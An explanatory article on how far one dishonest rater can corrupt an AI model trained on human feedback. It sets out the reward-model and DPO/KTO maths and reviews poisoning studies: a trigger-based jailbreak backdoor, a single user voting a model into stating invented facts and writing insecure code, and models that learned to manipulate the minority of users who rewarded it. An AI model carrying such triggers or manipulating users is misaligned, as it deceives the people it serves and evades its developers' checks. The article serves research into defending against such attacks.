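# How much damage one rogue annotator can do in a live human feedback loop

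## How one person's ratings reach a model's weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people rate highly. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers now use it alongside newer methods to shape how chatbots and coding assistants respond. The research literature also calls the raters annotators or labelers. Some are contractors who work through a queue of answers, and others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button under a reply.

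Some developers collect ratings once and train on them. Others run a live loop in which they release a model, collect ratings of its answers, update it and release it again, so one person's ratings can change the model that the next person uses. A rogue rater is someone whose ratings pull the model away from what the other raters or the developer want, through malice, carelessness or unusual taste. How far a rogue rater can pull it depends on how the developer turns ratings into changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes.

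### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes that route in detail. A crowdworker sent the model a question, a draft to edit or any other text task, and saw two answers. The worker picked the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from there. Each choice is a rating called a comparison, and a typical conversation yielded about four.

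Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. Each of these entered training as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, whether the worker had read carefully or decided in two seconds. At one stage, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, or about 4% each on average. The researchers vetted these workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, but did not check whether their choices agreed with anyone else's.

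The comparisons train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for each answer to a prompt. To connect rewards with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of contests between two items. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

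P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made more probable. It does this by minimising the loss, −log P(chosen answer preferred). For the same pair of answers, if the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31, and the update widens the gap with a force of 0.27, the probability that the formula had given to the other outcome. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap with a force of 0.73, which is 2.7 times as strong because the choice was less expected. Over many ratings,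 the two forces cancel when raters pick A 73% of the time, so the gap comes to match the frequency of people's choices. Bai and colleagues checked this match on comparisons held out of training. The predictions of a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings followed the curve very closely, while those of a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were slightly underconfident.

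The formula has no term for who made the choice, so it can't distinguish a liar from a person with minority tastes. It treats every rater's choices as noisy readings of one common scale of quality, which Lambert calls a useful approximation that often works well.

### From the score to the model

The model that writes the answers, and whose behaviour the developer wants to change, is the policy. In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes fresh answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The goal is to maximise

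average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from their starting values, and β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. No person looks at the answers in this step. A rating affects the policy indirectly, through whatever general pattern the reward model learned from it, so it can change answers to prompts that no rater saw.

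β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the known solution for the ideal policy under this penalty. The probability of each answer is its starting probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers changes the odds between them by a factor of 2.7, and a gap of 1 changes them by a factor of about 22,000. The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, but it explains why a small error in the reward model can cause a large change in behaviour.

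Rafailov and colleagues used that solution to remove the reward model altogether. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons. Write shift(y) for the logarithm of the policy's current probability of answer y divided by its starting probability. Then, for one comparison,

DPO loss = −log σ(β × (shift(chosen) − shift(rejected)))

The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β × shift in place of the reward. Each comparison has a weight between 0 and 1, which rises the more the policy's shifts contradict the label. On the first step every shift is zero, so every weight is one half. Once training has moved the policy towards the majority's taste, a rating that contradicts that taste gets the larger weight, as the unexpected choice did in the reward model. Lambert notes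 that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one more than the chosen one. This side effect makes DPO's results harder to predict, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that no rater judged.

Most users never compare two answers. They leave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on one, and KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can train on such single verdicts. In the default setting that *KTO* (2024) gives, with good and bad ratings weighted equally,

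KTO loss = 1 − σ(β × (shift(answer) − z)) for a thumbs-up, and 1 − σ(β × (z − shift(answer))) for a thumbs-down

where z is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. The loss falls when an answer with a thumbs-up gains more probability than this general drift accounts for, or when an answer with a thumbs-down gains less. The push is strongest when the answer's shift lies close to z and fades on both sides. A rating that flatly contradicts what the policy has already learned therefore loses force under KTO, while under DPO it gains force.

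### Offline, periodic and online training

In offline training, the developer works from a fixed set of ratings, so a rogue rater gets one chance to influence the result and the developer has time to inspect the data first. In online training, new ratings of the model's current answers keep arriving and the model keeps changing. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning in general, defining the offline case by a static dataset and the online case by data that the learner must gather through its own actions. In a live feedback loop, changing the model therefore also changes what later raters see. If a false answer becomes more common, the rogue rater gets more chances to praise it and honest raters get more chances to mark it down.

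Much of what papers call online training happens in rounds, in which the developer collects ratings for a while, updates the model, and collects again. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes three steps in each round. The developer trains the reward model on all comparisons so far, updates the policy against it, and has people compare pairs of the new policy's answers. These comparisons join the old ones for the next round. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly. Over about five weeks they collected 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week, and trained on them together with about 140,000 earlier ones, so one week's ratings made up around 3% of the data. Meta trained Llama 2 on a similar weekly schedule, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture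 throughout. Keeping old ratings dilutes each new one, but it also means that a bad rating stays in the data for every later round until someone removes it.

At the extreme, developers update the model after every comparison. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) contrasts this with the usual practice for language models, where each update takes so many resources that developers gather a very large number of comparisons first.

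Companies differ widely in how close they come to a continuous loop. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has written that most providers train on static datasets or use paid labelers and release a new model every few months. Its own model Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar loop for Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. They turn users' reactions, such as keeping an edit or sending a dissatisfied follow-up, into rewards, and they test each candidate version before release. The signal is noisy and needs large batches before progress shows,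 so each cycle draws on billions of tokens (fragments of words) from user interactions, which means even a fast loop can spread influence over the model across many people.

In any of these arrangements, a single rater's share of the ratings can be measured against the feedback budget or the batch. The feedback budget is the number of human ratings available for an update or for a whole training run. A batch is the group of ratings used for one update, and it can contain anywhere from a handful to millions. An update can be a single adjustment of the weights, for which *KTO* recommends between 8 and 128 ratings, or a weekly release, which may contain a great many such adjustments. Ten ratings from one person are 16% of a batch of 64 and about 0.2% of a batch of 4,400.

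### Four kinds of rogue rater

The random rater answers without reading, perhaps to collect the fee. These choices carry no information, though half of them match everyone else's by chance.

The reversing rater picks the worse answer every time, whether from malice or misunderstanding. Workers in Bai and colleagues' project had to choose the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmful answer in another, which was meant to expose the model's faults. A worker who confused the two tasks would have reversed every judgement without meaning to.

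The targeted rater judges honestly on most questions but lies about one chosen subject, such as a product, a public figure or a programming habit. Only this rater needs a plan. The lies are poisoned ratings in the strict sense, meaning ratings given to change the model's behaviour in a way the developer does not want.

The unusual rater is sincere. This person may prefer blunt answers where others like warm ones, or may know that the popular answer is wrong. This category is large because honest disagreement is common. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal.

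The Bradley-Terry formula shows how differently these raters affect the result. In the pair with a gap of 1, ordinary raters choose A 73% of the time. If one rogue rater supplies a tenth of the ratings on that pair, a random rater lowers A's share to 71% and the gap to 0.89, while a reversing rater lowers them to 68% and 0.78. A stays well ahead in both cases. In a closer pair, with a gap of 0.1, ordinary raters choose A 52.5% of the time. A targeted rater who always picks B and supplies a tenth of the ratings lowers A's share to 47% and the gap to −0.11. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy changes from favouring A by 2.7 to 1 to favouring B by 3 to 1.

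The overall share of bad ratings is their fraction of all ratings, and the local share is their fraction of the ratings on one kind of question. A tenth of all ratings is a lot for one person to submit, but a tenth of the ratings on a single subject may be a few dozen. On a subject that nobody else asks about, a single rater's bad ratings can have a local share of 100% and a negligible overall share.

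### What the rater controls

Raters have the least influence when they choose only the label. The developer supplies the prompt and the model generates the answers, so a rater can reinforce only behavior the model already shows. If the model never recommends a certain product, the rater can't reward it for doing so.

A rater who also chooses the prompt can try to elicit the behaviour they want. Users of a public chatbot choose their own prompts, as did Anthropic's crowdworkers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who picks the prompt and the label, while the model writes every answer. But the attacker can still make a particular answer likely by choosing the right prompt. Choosing prompts can also raise the rater's local share, because the rater decides which subject to ask about and how often.

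The third power is to write the answer text. Anyone who supplies ready-made comparisons or can tamper with the dataset has this power. Training can then raise the probability of sentences that the model would almost never have produced. According to Hillel and colleagues, earlier studies of poisoned preference data typically assumed an attacker with this much control, so their results do not carry over directly to someone who can only rate answers.

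### What counts as damage

The broadest kind of damage is when a model's answers get worse in general. Raters who choose at random or reverse their ratings tend to cause this, because their errors fall on every subject. It is also the easiest kind to notice, since average ratings and standard test scores fall.

A second kind of damage is a change to one behaviour in a model that otherwise works as before. Hillel and colleagues tried to plant invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits. To find the upper limit of what the training method could absorb, they first let themselves write the answers and poisoned 10% of 2,000 training examples. In multiple-choice questions about the invented facts, the model then picked the falsehood 97% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning only went from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who watched only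 that score would have seen nothing wrong.

The third kind is a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a trigger such as a word or phrase. Tests without the trigger cannot detect it, and ordinary raters will rarely see it, so their ratings do little to correct it. To plant a backdoor, a rogue rater has to rate responses to prompts that contain the trigger, which is far easier for someone who also writes the prompts.

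### Where opinions divide

There are four competing views on how much of this damage one person can do. The first is that one rater has little effect because thousands of others outweigh the bad ratings. The second is that a few hundred ratings from one person are enough to do the damage. The third is that developers can find dishonest raters by comparing them with others. The fourth is that unusual raters are often not faulty, so removing them does harm of its own. These views differ on whether the number of bad ratings or their share matters, whether frequent updates based on few ratings give one person more power, whether checks can catch a rater who lies only about some things, and whether the training method can limit one rater's influence.

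## The view that one rater has little effect

On this view, a rogue rater has little effect because thousands of honest ratings outweigh theirs. Bai and colleagues relied partly on this idea. They left individual labels unchecked, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve them as well as a smaller dataset with closer checks. The training process strengthens the case, because each label affects the policy only through the reward model, and a rater who only picks between answers can't write their own.

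### Why random errors cancel

Suppose ordinary raters choose answer A with frequency q, and each label flips by accident with probability p. In the training data, A then wins with frequency

q′ = p + (1 − 2p) × q

If a fraction p of the labels is flipped, A's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2p, so A stays ahead as long as p is below one half. If ordinary raters choose A 73% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels lowers that to 59%. One person who supplies 1% of the ratings and reverses them all lowers it by only half a percentage point.

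The same factor appears in reinforcement learning with automated tests in place of raters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write short Python programs. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a whole group of attempts at a problem. This multiplies the average update by 1 − 2p without changing its direction, though that may not hold once the algorithm caps large updates. The trained model's score stayed within one point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped sharply from 40% onward. Because there were so few runs, the true loss at 20% could be as large as three points.

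*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports no safe level of noise on mathematics problems, with measurable losses when 20–30% of the reference answers were wrong. But a single careless person in a large pool could never cause error rates this high alone.

### What the reward model smooths away

The best evidence for smoothing comes from Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models of several sizes on four public datasets of comparisons and flipped a growing share of the labels at random. Accuracy fell little until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. The models became less sure, with predicted probabilities moving towards 50%, but did not learn reversed preferences. Accuracy only counts which answer gets the higher score, so a reward model can lose much of its confidence and still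 be rated as accurate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance in a newer 8-billion-parameter model, which stayed competitive on standard tests with 25% of its labels randomised.

Some models did worse than the average. With 30% of the labels in Anthropic's data flipped, one of Shen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models kept only 79% of its best accuracy. If its best accuracy was around 70%, it fell to about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

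Lost confidence also matters in its own right, because the policy trains on the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured that gap in two reward models trained on about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. The average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it changed which answer the reward model scored higher in 11% of test pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites an earlier result in which a 10% rise in flipped preferences cut the trained model's win rate by 30%.

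In these experiments, random errors start to do some harm when they affect around a tenth of all labels, well before the harm shows up in accuracy. A rater who supplies one rating in a thousand, whether random or reversed, is far below that share.

### A deliberate lie that stopped halfway

A rater who gives false labels according to a plan is a harder test of this view. Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran the main early experiment on this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker, a rater in a pipeline like Anthropic's, adds a secret trigger to prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and marks the more harmful reply as better. The aim is to create a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

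Hiring raters would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack. They took the roughly 42,000 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had published, added the trigger to a random subset and swapped the labels in that subset. They then trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On test prompts with the trigger, it scored the safer answer higher about 75% of the time before poisoning and 44% of the time afterwards, so it now scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. With 4% of the data poisoned, the safer answer scored higher only about 30% of the time. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy barely changed even with 10% of the data poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the attack.

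Averaging gave no protection here because no honest rater had ever used the trigger. The attacker's share was 0.5% overall but 100% on triggered prompts.

The policy was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained chat models against the poisoned reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared their answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The hidden behaviour appeared in the final model only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, or roughly 2,100 conversations, and it was stronger at 10%. The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

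The attacker loses direct control at this second stage, because the reward model scores the policy's new answers. For the harmful behaviour to spread, the policy must produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt on its own, and the reward model must score it clearly above the safe alternatives. With little poisoning, triggered prompts are rare in training and the reward model's error is small. Rando and Tramèr reused the same prompts in both stages, so more poisoning makes triggered prompts more common as well as increasing the error. They also suspect that RLHF resists bad labels because it already has to work with raters who often disagree, though they did not test this separately.

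The 5% figure depends on the set-up. With two passes of PPO over the prompts, 3% was enough, although the result was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. An attacker who poisoned only conversations about murder also succeeded at 3%, but the behaviour hardly spread to other subjects. Reinforcement learning also had a drawback for the defender, because when the attack succeeded, it worked on subjects that the attacker had never touched. Ordinary supervised training on the same poisoned data produced no such general effect.

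Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for a real attacker, while *GREAT* (2025), a later paper on hidden triggers, describes 1–5% as minimal. Which description fits depends on how much of the data each person supplies. Bai and colleagues' busiest crowdworkers each supplied about 4%, so one of them could have come close to the required share by lying throughout, but a single user among a chatbot's millions could not.

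Some of the experiment's assumptions favour the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, and reusing the prompts carried the trigger into the second stage. Others may have weakened the attack. The answers came from Anthropic's earlier models, so the attacker could not look for prompts that worked well on the model under attack. The dataset was also fixed in advance, and Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might unfold differently if raters supplied new ratings during training.

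### How many comparisons it takes to force a policy

An experiment shows how well one attack works, but a cleverer attack might need fewer ratings. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study mathematically the smallest number of invented comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset for training to end within a set distance of the attacker's target policy.

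The answer depends on how hard one comparison can pull, given that the Bradley-Terry loss gives expected outcomes less force. If the target rewards put a gap of x between the two answers, the useful pull is

x / (1 + exp(x))

This peaks at about 0.28, when x is about 1.28. An attacker can't exceed that limit by using a more extreme pair of answers and has to add more comparisons, though these can all be copies of one well-chosen comparison.

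For RLHF with no honest data, the number the attacker needs is at most

λ × ‖w‖² / 0.28

Here w is the set of reward-model weights that would produce the target policy, ‖w‖ is its length, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. If the dataset already holds n honest comparisons of single answers, the limit becomes

(λ × ‖w‖² + 2n × ‖w‖) / 0.28

When λ is 1 and ‖w‖ is 5, the attacker needs at most 90 comparisons if there is no honest data, and at most about 36,000 if there are 1,000 honest comparisons.

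The figure of 36,000 invented comparisons is only an upper bound, so it supports dilution less strongly than it appears to. That many would guarantee success, but 500 might also be enough. If the honest ratings already favour the target, the attacker needs none.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum. Leaving out some rounding, the attacker needs at least

λ × (d − t)² / 0.28 − n

comparisons, where d is the distance between the weights of the starting policy and those of the target, and t is the error the attacker will accept. The honest comparisons count against this minimum, because in the worst case all of them happen to pull towards the target. Once n is large enough, the minimum falls below zero and rules nothing out. So the theory has no proof that a large honest dataset keeps an attacker at bay. It does suggest that the further the target lies from the starting model,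 the better DPO holds its position compared with RLHF.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Rewards must be a weighted sum of fixed features, and policies must have a similarly simple form, which real language models do not have. The attacker must also know the whole training set-up and be able to construct a pair of answers with any difference in features. A rater who only picks between two answers from the model has much less freedom, and Nika and colleagues leave attacks that only flip labels to future work. A rater would also struggle to plan an attack so precisely. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preferences affect the policy in a way that is "less direct and harder to predict" than numerical rewards.

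### Where the averaging argument fails

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not errors that honest raters share. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. A larger crowd with the same preference would only have taught it to the model more firmly.

Errors also persist when they are concentrated in the closest choices. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, flipping the clearest choices left most of the reward signal intact, but flipping the closest ones nearly destroyed it. In the smaller reward model, flipping the clearest choices changed which answer won in 23% of test pairs, compared with 40% for the closest. No single rater could flip 30% of a large dataset, but the comparison shows that the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage.

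A few votes can change a close result even when the total is very large. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks AI models by users' votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. Removing the most influential 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, changed which model came first. The team picked those votes with hindsight, which a rater could not do, and a leaderboard is simpler than a reward model. But both use the same formula, and in both, very little data can reverse a narrow gap. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) challenges dilution more directly, arguing from attacks on pretraining and fine-tuning data that the effect depends on the number of bad examples, not their percentage.

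A small feedback budget weakens the argument even when the honest ratings cover the same question. Suppose honest raters prefer A 52.5% of the time and a targeted rater casts ten votes for B. If there are 4,400 total ratings, A's share falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. If there are only 64, it falls to 44%, and B wins. Honest raters also offset the targeted votes less reliably in the smaller batch, because chance alone typically moves the result by about six points either way with 64 ratings, compared with less than one point with 4,400. Those chance movements tend to cancel over many batches, but the targeted rater pushes the result the same way every time.

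DPO and KTO do not use a separate reward model, so they also lack the second stage that stopped smaller doses of poisoned data from working in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. A live loop also gives the attacker back some of the control that this stage took away. Rando and Tramèr's simulated rater never saw what the new policy wrote, but a user of a live system can ask each new version the same kind of question and reward the first answer that leans the way they want. Hillel and colleagues' 2025 experiment tests how much a single user can influence a model with ratings alone.

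## The view that a few hundred ratings from one person are enough

On this view, one person can change what a chatbot tells everyone else by rating a few hundred of its answers, even though users can't write the answers themselves. The main evidence is a July 2025 study by Hillel and colleagues at MIT and IBM, who later revised it to add a second model and a second training method.

Dilution was one reason to think that training on users' votes was safe. Many researchers also thought that training on ratings changes a model's tone and style but not its knowledge. Hillel and colleagues tested both assumptions with an attacker who can only write prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

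### Rewarding an answer the model gives half the time

In this attack, a user who wants a model to describe an invented animal as real writes a prompt that gets the false answer about half the time and an acceptable one otherwise, then rewards the false answer and marks down the other. If the user simply asked about the animal, the model would almost never describe it as real, so there would be nothing to reward. Telling the model to pretend would get the false answer every time, but a thumbs-up would then have little effect because the answer was already certain.

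A simplified calculation shows why one half is the best rate. Imagine a model with only two possible answers, and let p be the current probability of the false one. At the start of KTO training, a thumbs-up raises the model's internal score for the false answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The user has the chance to give that thumbs-up in a fraction p of attempts, so the average push per attempt is proportional to

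p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The user adds the same amount again by voting thumbs-down on the acceptable answer, and so gains whichever answer appears.

These votes directly affect the model's response to an odd prompt, while the user wants to change its responses to ordinary ones. The attack depends on the change spreading to ordinary prompts through training, since adjusting the weights for one prompt also affects answers to similar prompts. In a stronger version, the attack prompt also contains the ordinary question that other people would ask, which makes the two prompts more alike.

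On a conference poster, Hillel and colleagues report that, when prompted this way, Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, gave the false answer 68% of the time, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and OpenAI's more capable GPT-5 43%. These figures include answers that mixed the false claim with correct information, because a thumbs-up reinforces every word of an answer. The team did not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so they tested only the first half of the attack on that model.

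### Two hundred bad ratings in two thousand

The team trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned, in the main experiment and cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The clean ratings came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers to general requests, rated by GPT-4 rather than people. A script produced the poisoned ratings by imitating the log of a user carrying out the attack and assigning every vote.

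The invented facts were about two imaginary animals, with details such as a third tail. The false financial news was four headlines, including one about a 9% fall in US share prices in one day and one about the cancellation of a new iPhone. The insecure programming habit was skipping the check that a website is genuine.

The training used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Each update used 33 ratings, typically three of them poisoned, and one pass through the data took about 60 updates. A run took less than an hour on a single high-end graphics processor.

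### Success in multiple-choice tests

Before the attack, Zephyr chose the false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time when the alternative was a sensible answer. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attack prompts had included the ordinary question. For the false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%, or to 86.7% according to the poster. The poisoned model chose insecure code in 53% of cases. Its general-knowledge score again hardly changed.

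The animal questions had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. A score of 51% therefore means that training removed the model's strong preference for the sensible answer without giving it a clear preference for the false one. A score of 65% shows a real but modest preference for the false answer. The result for financial news is stronger, although the model already chose the false headline a third of the time before the attack. The code questions had three options, so 53% is well above the 33% expected from guessing.

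Another reason for caution about the factual questions is that some false options came from the same pool of statements that the team had used in training. A model can favour a sentence because its wording is familiar, without having learned to make the claim in its own words.

The most direct challenge to the idea that clean ratings dilute poisoned ones came from a larger dataset, where the attack still succeeded 73% of the time with only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones. The poisoned share had dropped from 10% to about 1%, and at 33 ratings per adjustment, most adjustments would have contained no poisoned rating. The attack probably still worked because few clean ratings concerned the attacker's subject, so poisoned ratings made up a much larger share of the ratings on that subject. On the poster, Hillel and colleagues also report that ordinary ratings helped the poisoned behaviour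 spread to new prompts.

Nika and colleagues' theory gives much larger numbers, but for an attacker who wants to bring the whole policy close to a chosen target. It does not contradict this result, because changing the answer to one question that honest raters never ask is a much smaller task.

### Weaker results in open-ended answers

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements, so a false belief that appears only in multiple-choice tests would do little harm. Hillel and colleagues therefore also asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. GPT-4o gave most weight to whether an answer repeated or paraphrased the false claims and some weight to subtler signs of influence. A combined score of at least 0.4 out of 1 counted as a success for the attacker, so an answer could count without repeating the whole claim. The team reviewed a large sample of GPT-4o's early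 verdicts by hand and improved its instructions where they disagreed. In the final check, they agreed with every verdict they reviewed.

In this harder test, the insecure programming habit appeared in 60% of open-ended answers, but the invented facts appeared much less often. The poster gives success rates of 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news, even with a large volume of training data. In the paper, the success rate was only 16% when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned.

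The training method can teach such facts. When the team wrote the false answers themselves to test the upper limit, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. The attack therefore seems to lose strength when the attacker has to work through special prompts. The model learns to prefer the false answer in the situation where that answer earned a thumbs-up, and only part of that preference carries over to a plain question.

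*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs* gives another example of behaviour that stays tied to its context. It also reports training models with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, in this case from simulated users. When only 2% of those users would reward manipulative answers, the model learned to manipulate them and behaved normally towards everyone else. The votes of a small minority had a strong effect, but only on how the model treated that minority. A rogue rater who wants to mislead the public needs the effect to reach other users.

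Insecure code may spread more easily than an invented animal because programmers do sometimes switch off this check, and a model trained on public code has probably seen many examples. The attacker only has to make a familiar pattern more common, rather than introduce a new one. The attack prompts are also ordinary coding requests with something added.

The test may also have been too strict for the financial news, because its open-ended questions were general ones about what something was. A model could have absorbed a false report of an interest-rate rise, but a description of the Federal Reserve would not need to mention it. A question about recent interest rates would have been a fairer test of that damage.

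Changing the training method did not make the attack stronger. Hillel and colleagues repeated their baseline experiments with DPO, using the same model, datasets and poisoned shares, and the success rates were 11% and 5%. They conclude that the weakness is not specific to KTO, but the figures support this only in the sense that the attack did not fail completely. DPO gives extra weight to unexpected ratings, but this did not lead to high success rates here.

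### From a script to a person

One person could easily cast the votes in the main experiment. At one vote a minute, 200 votes take a little over three hours. The 5,000 votes used for the 16% result would take about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks.

Reaching the same share of the data is harder. Hillel and colleagues describe poisoned shares of 10% to 40% as moderate, but even Bai and colleagues' busiest crowdworkers each supplied well under 10% of the data. The run with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 is more realistic. One contractor could submit 100 ratings in a week, although in Bai and colleagues' project they would have made up less than 0.1% of the data once older ratings were included. A popular chatbot may collect far more votes than that project did, and an experiment with 10,000 clean ratings can't show whether 100 bad ones would still matter among millions.

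Every poisoned vote in the simulation entered training, but a company that receives more votes than it needs may train on only a sample. If it keeps one vote in 50, a user has to cast 5,000 to get 100 into the data. Hillel and colleagues also did not filter votes or limit the number per user, and they acknowledge that companies may already have private filters that block such an attack.

Varying the wording of the attack prompts did not weaken the attack. A mixture of several wordings worked as well as a single one in multiple-choice tests and about 2.5% better in open-ended ones. A filter for these unusual prompts would therefore have to recognise the general strategy, not just one phrase.

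It is also unknown how long the effect lasts. Hillel and colleagues call the changes "persistent", but their experiment used single offline training runs, with no later round of honest ratings that might have undone the damage. In a live loop, honest users would have few chances to correct a false answer that the model gave only occasionally.

The choice of models and method also limits the conclusions. Hillel and colleagues trained two models, both with about 7 billion parameters, and did not test a system with a separate reward model. In that kind of system, Rando and Tramèr's smaller amounts of poisoned data had not affected the policy. Hillel and colleagues also warn that their results from two invented animals, four headlines and one programming habit may depend on that particular content.

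The experiment shows that a few hundred votes can make a small model write insecure code much more often and accept a false statement when someone offers it as an option. There is only weak evidence that they can make a model state invented facts to other users who haven't mentioned them, so the experiment does not establish that one person can rewrite a chatbot's knowledge.

### Votes in deployed systems

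At least one major developer trains on users' votes. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on ChatGPT's answers to help shape its models' behaviour. OpenAI published this after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Its *Expanding on sycophancy* lists an additional reward signal based on those votes among several changes that may have contributed to the flattery.

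The episode suggests that votes can change a deployed model in ways its developer did not intend. It is much weaker evidence about what a lone attacker could do, because the votes came from ChatGPT's users in general, and many sincere people make the same error of favoring flattery. OpenAI also combined the votes with other reward signals, while Hillel and colleagues trained on ratings alone.

Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major developers about the attack. No developer appears to have responded in public, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on a larger model. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secret tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) mention that someone without inside access could poison a model by drawing out an unwanted answer and upvoting it. They recommend that the US government organise exercises in which private security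 companies try to poison frontier models. If a developer let such a company use the ordinary feedback buttons, the exercise could measure how many votes from one account it takes to poison a production system with its real volume of feedback and its filters switched on.

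## The view that dishonest raters can be found by comparing raters

On this view, a developer can catch a rogue rater before training by comparing their judgements with other people's. Hillel and colleagues' simulated attacker faced no such check. The idea comes from crowdsourcing, in which an organisation sends small tasks, such as labelling photographs, to many people online. Nobody knows the right labels in advance, but when several people label the same items, the pattern of their agreement can show who is reliable.

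### Majority voting

The simplest method is to ask several raters about each item and keep the most common answer. If raters are better than chance and make their mistakes independently, the risk of a wrong result falls exponentially as more of them vote. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain that this often works poorly in practice because a careless rater's vote counts as much as a careful one's, and collecting enough votes on every item is expensive. Weighted voting counts reliable raters' votes more heavily, but the developer first has to find out who those raters are.

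### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Suppose every item has one right answer out of two, and two raters are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their mistakes are independent,

agreement rate = q₁ × q₂ + (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂)

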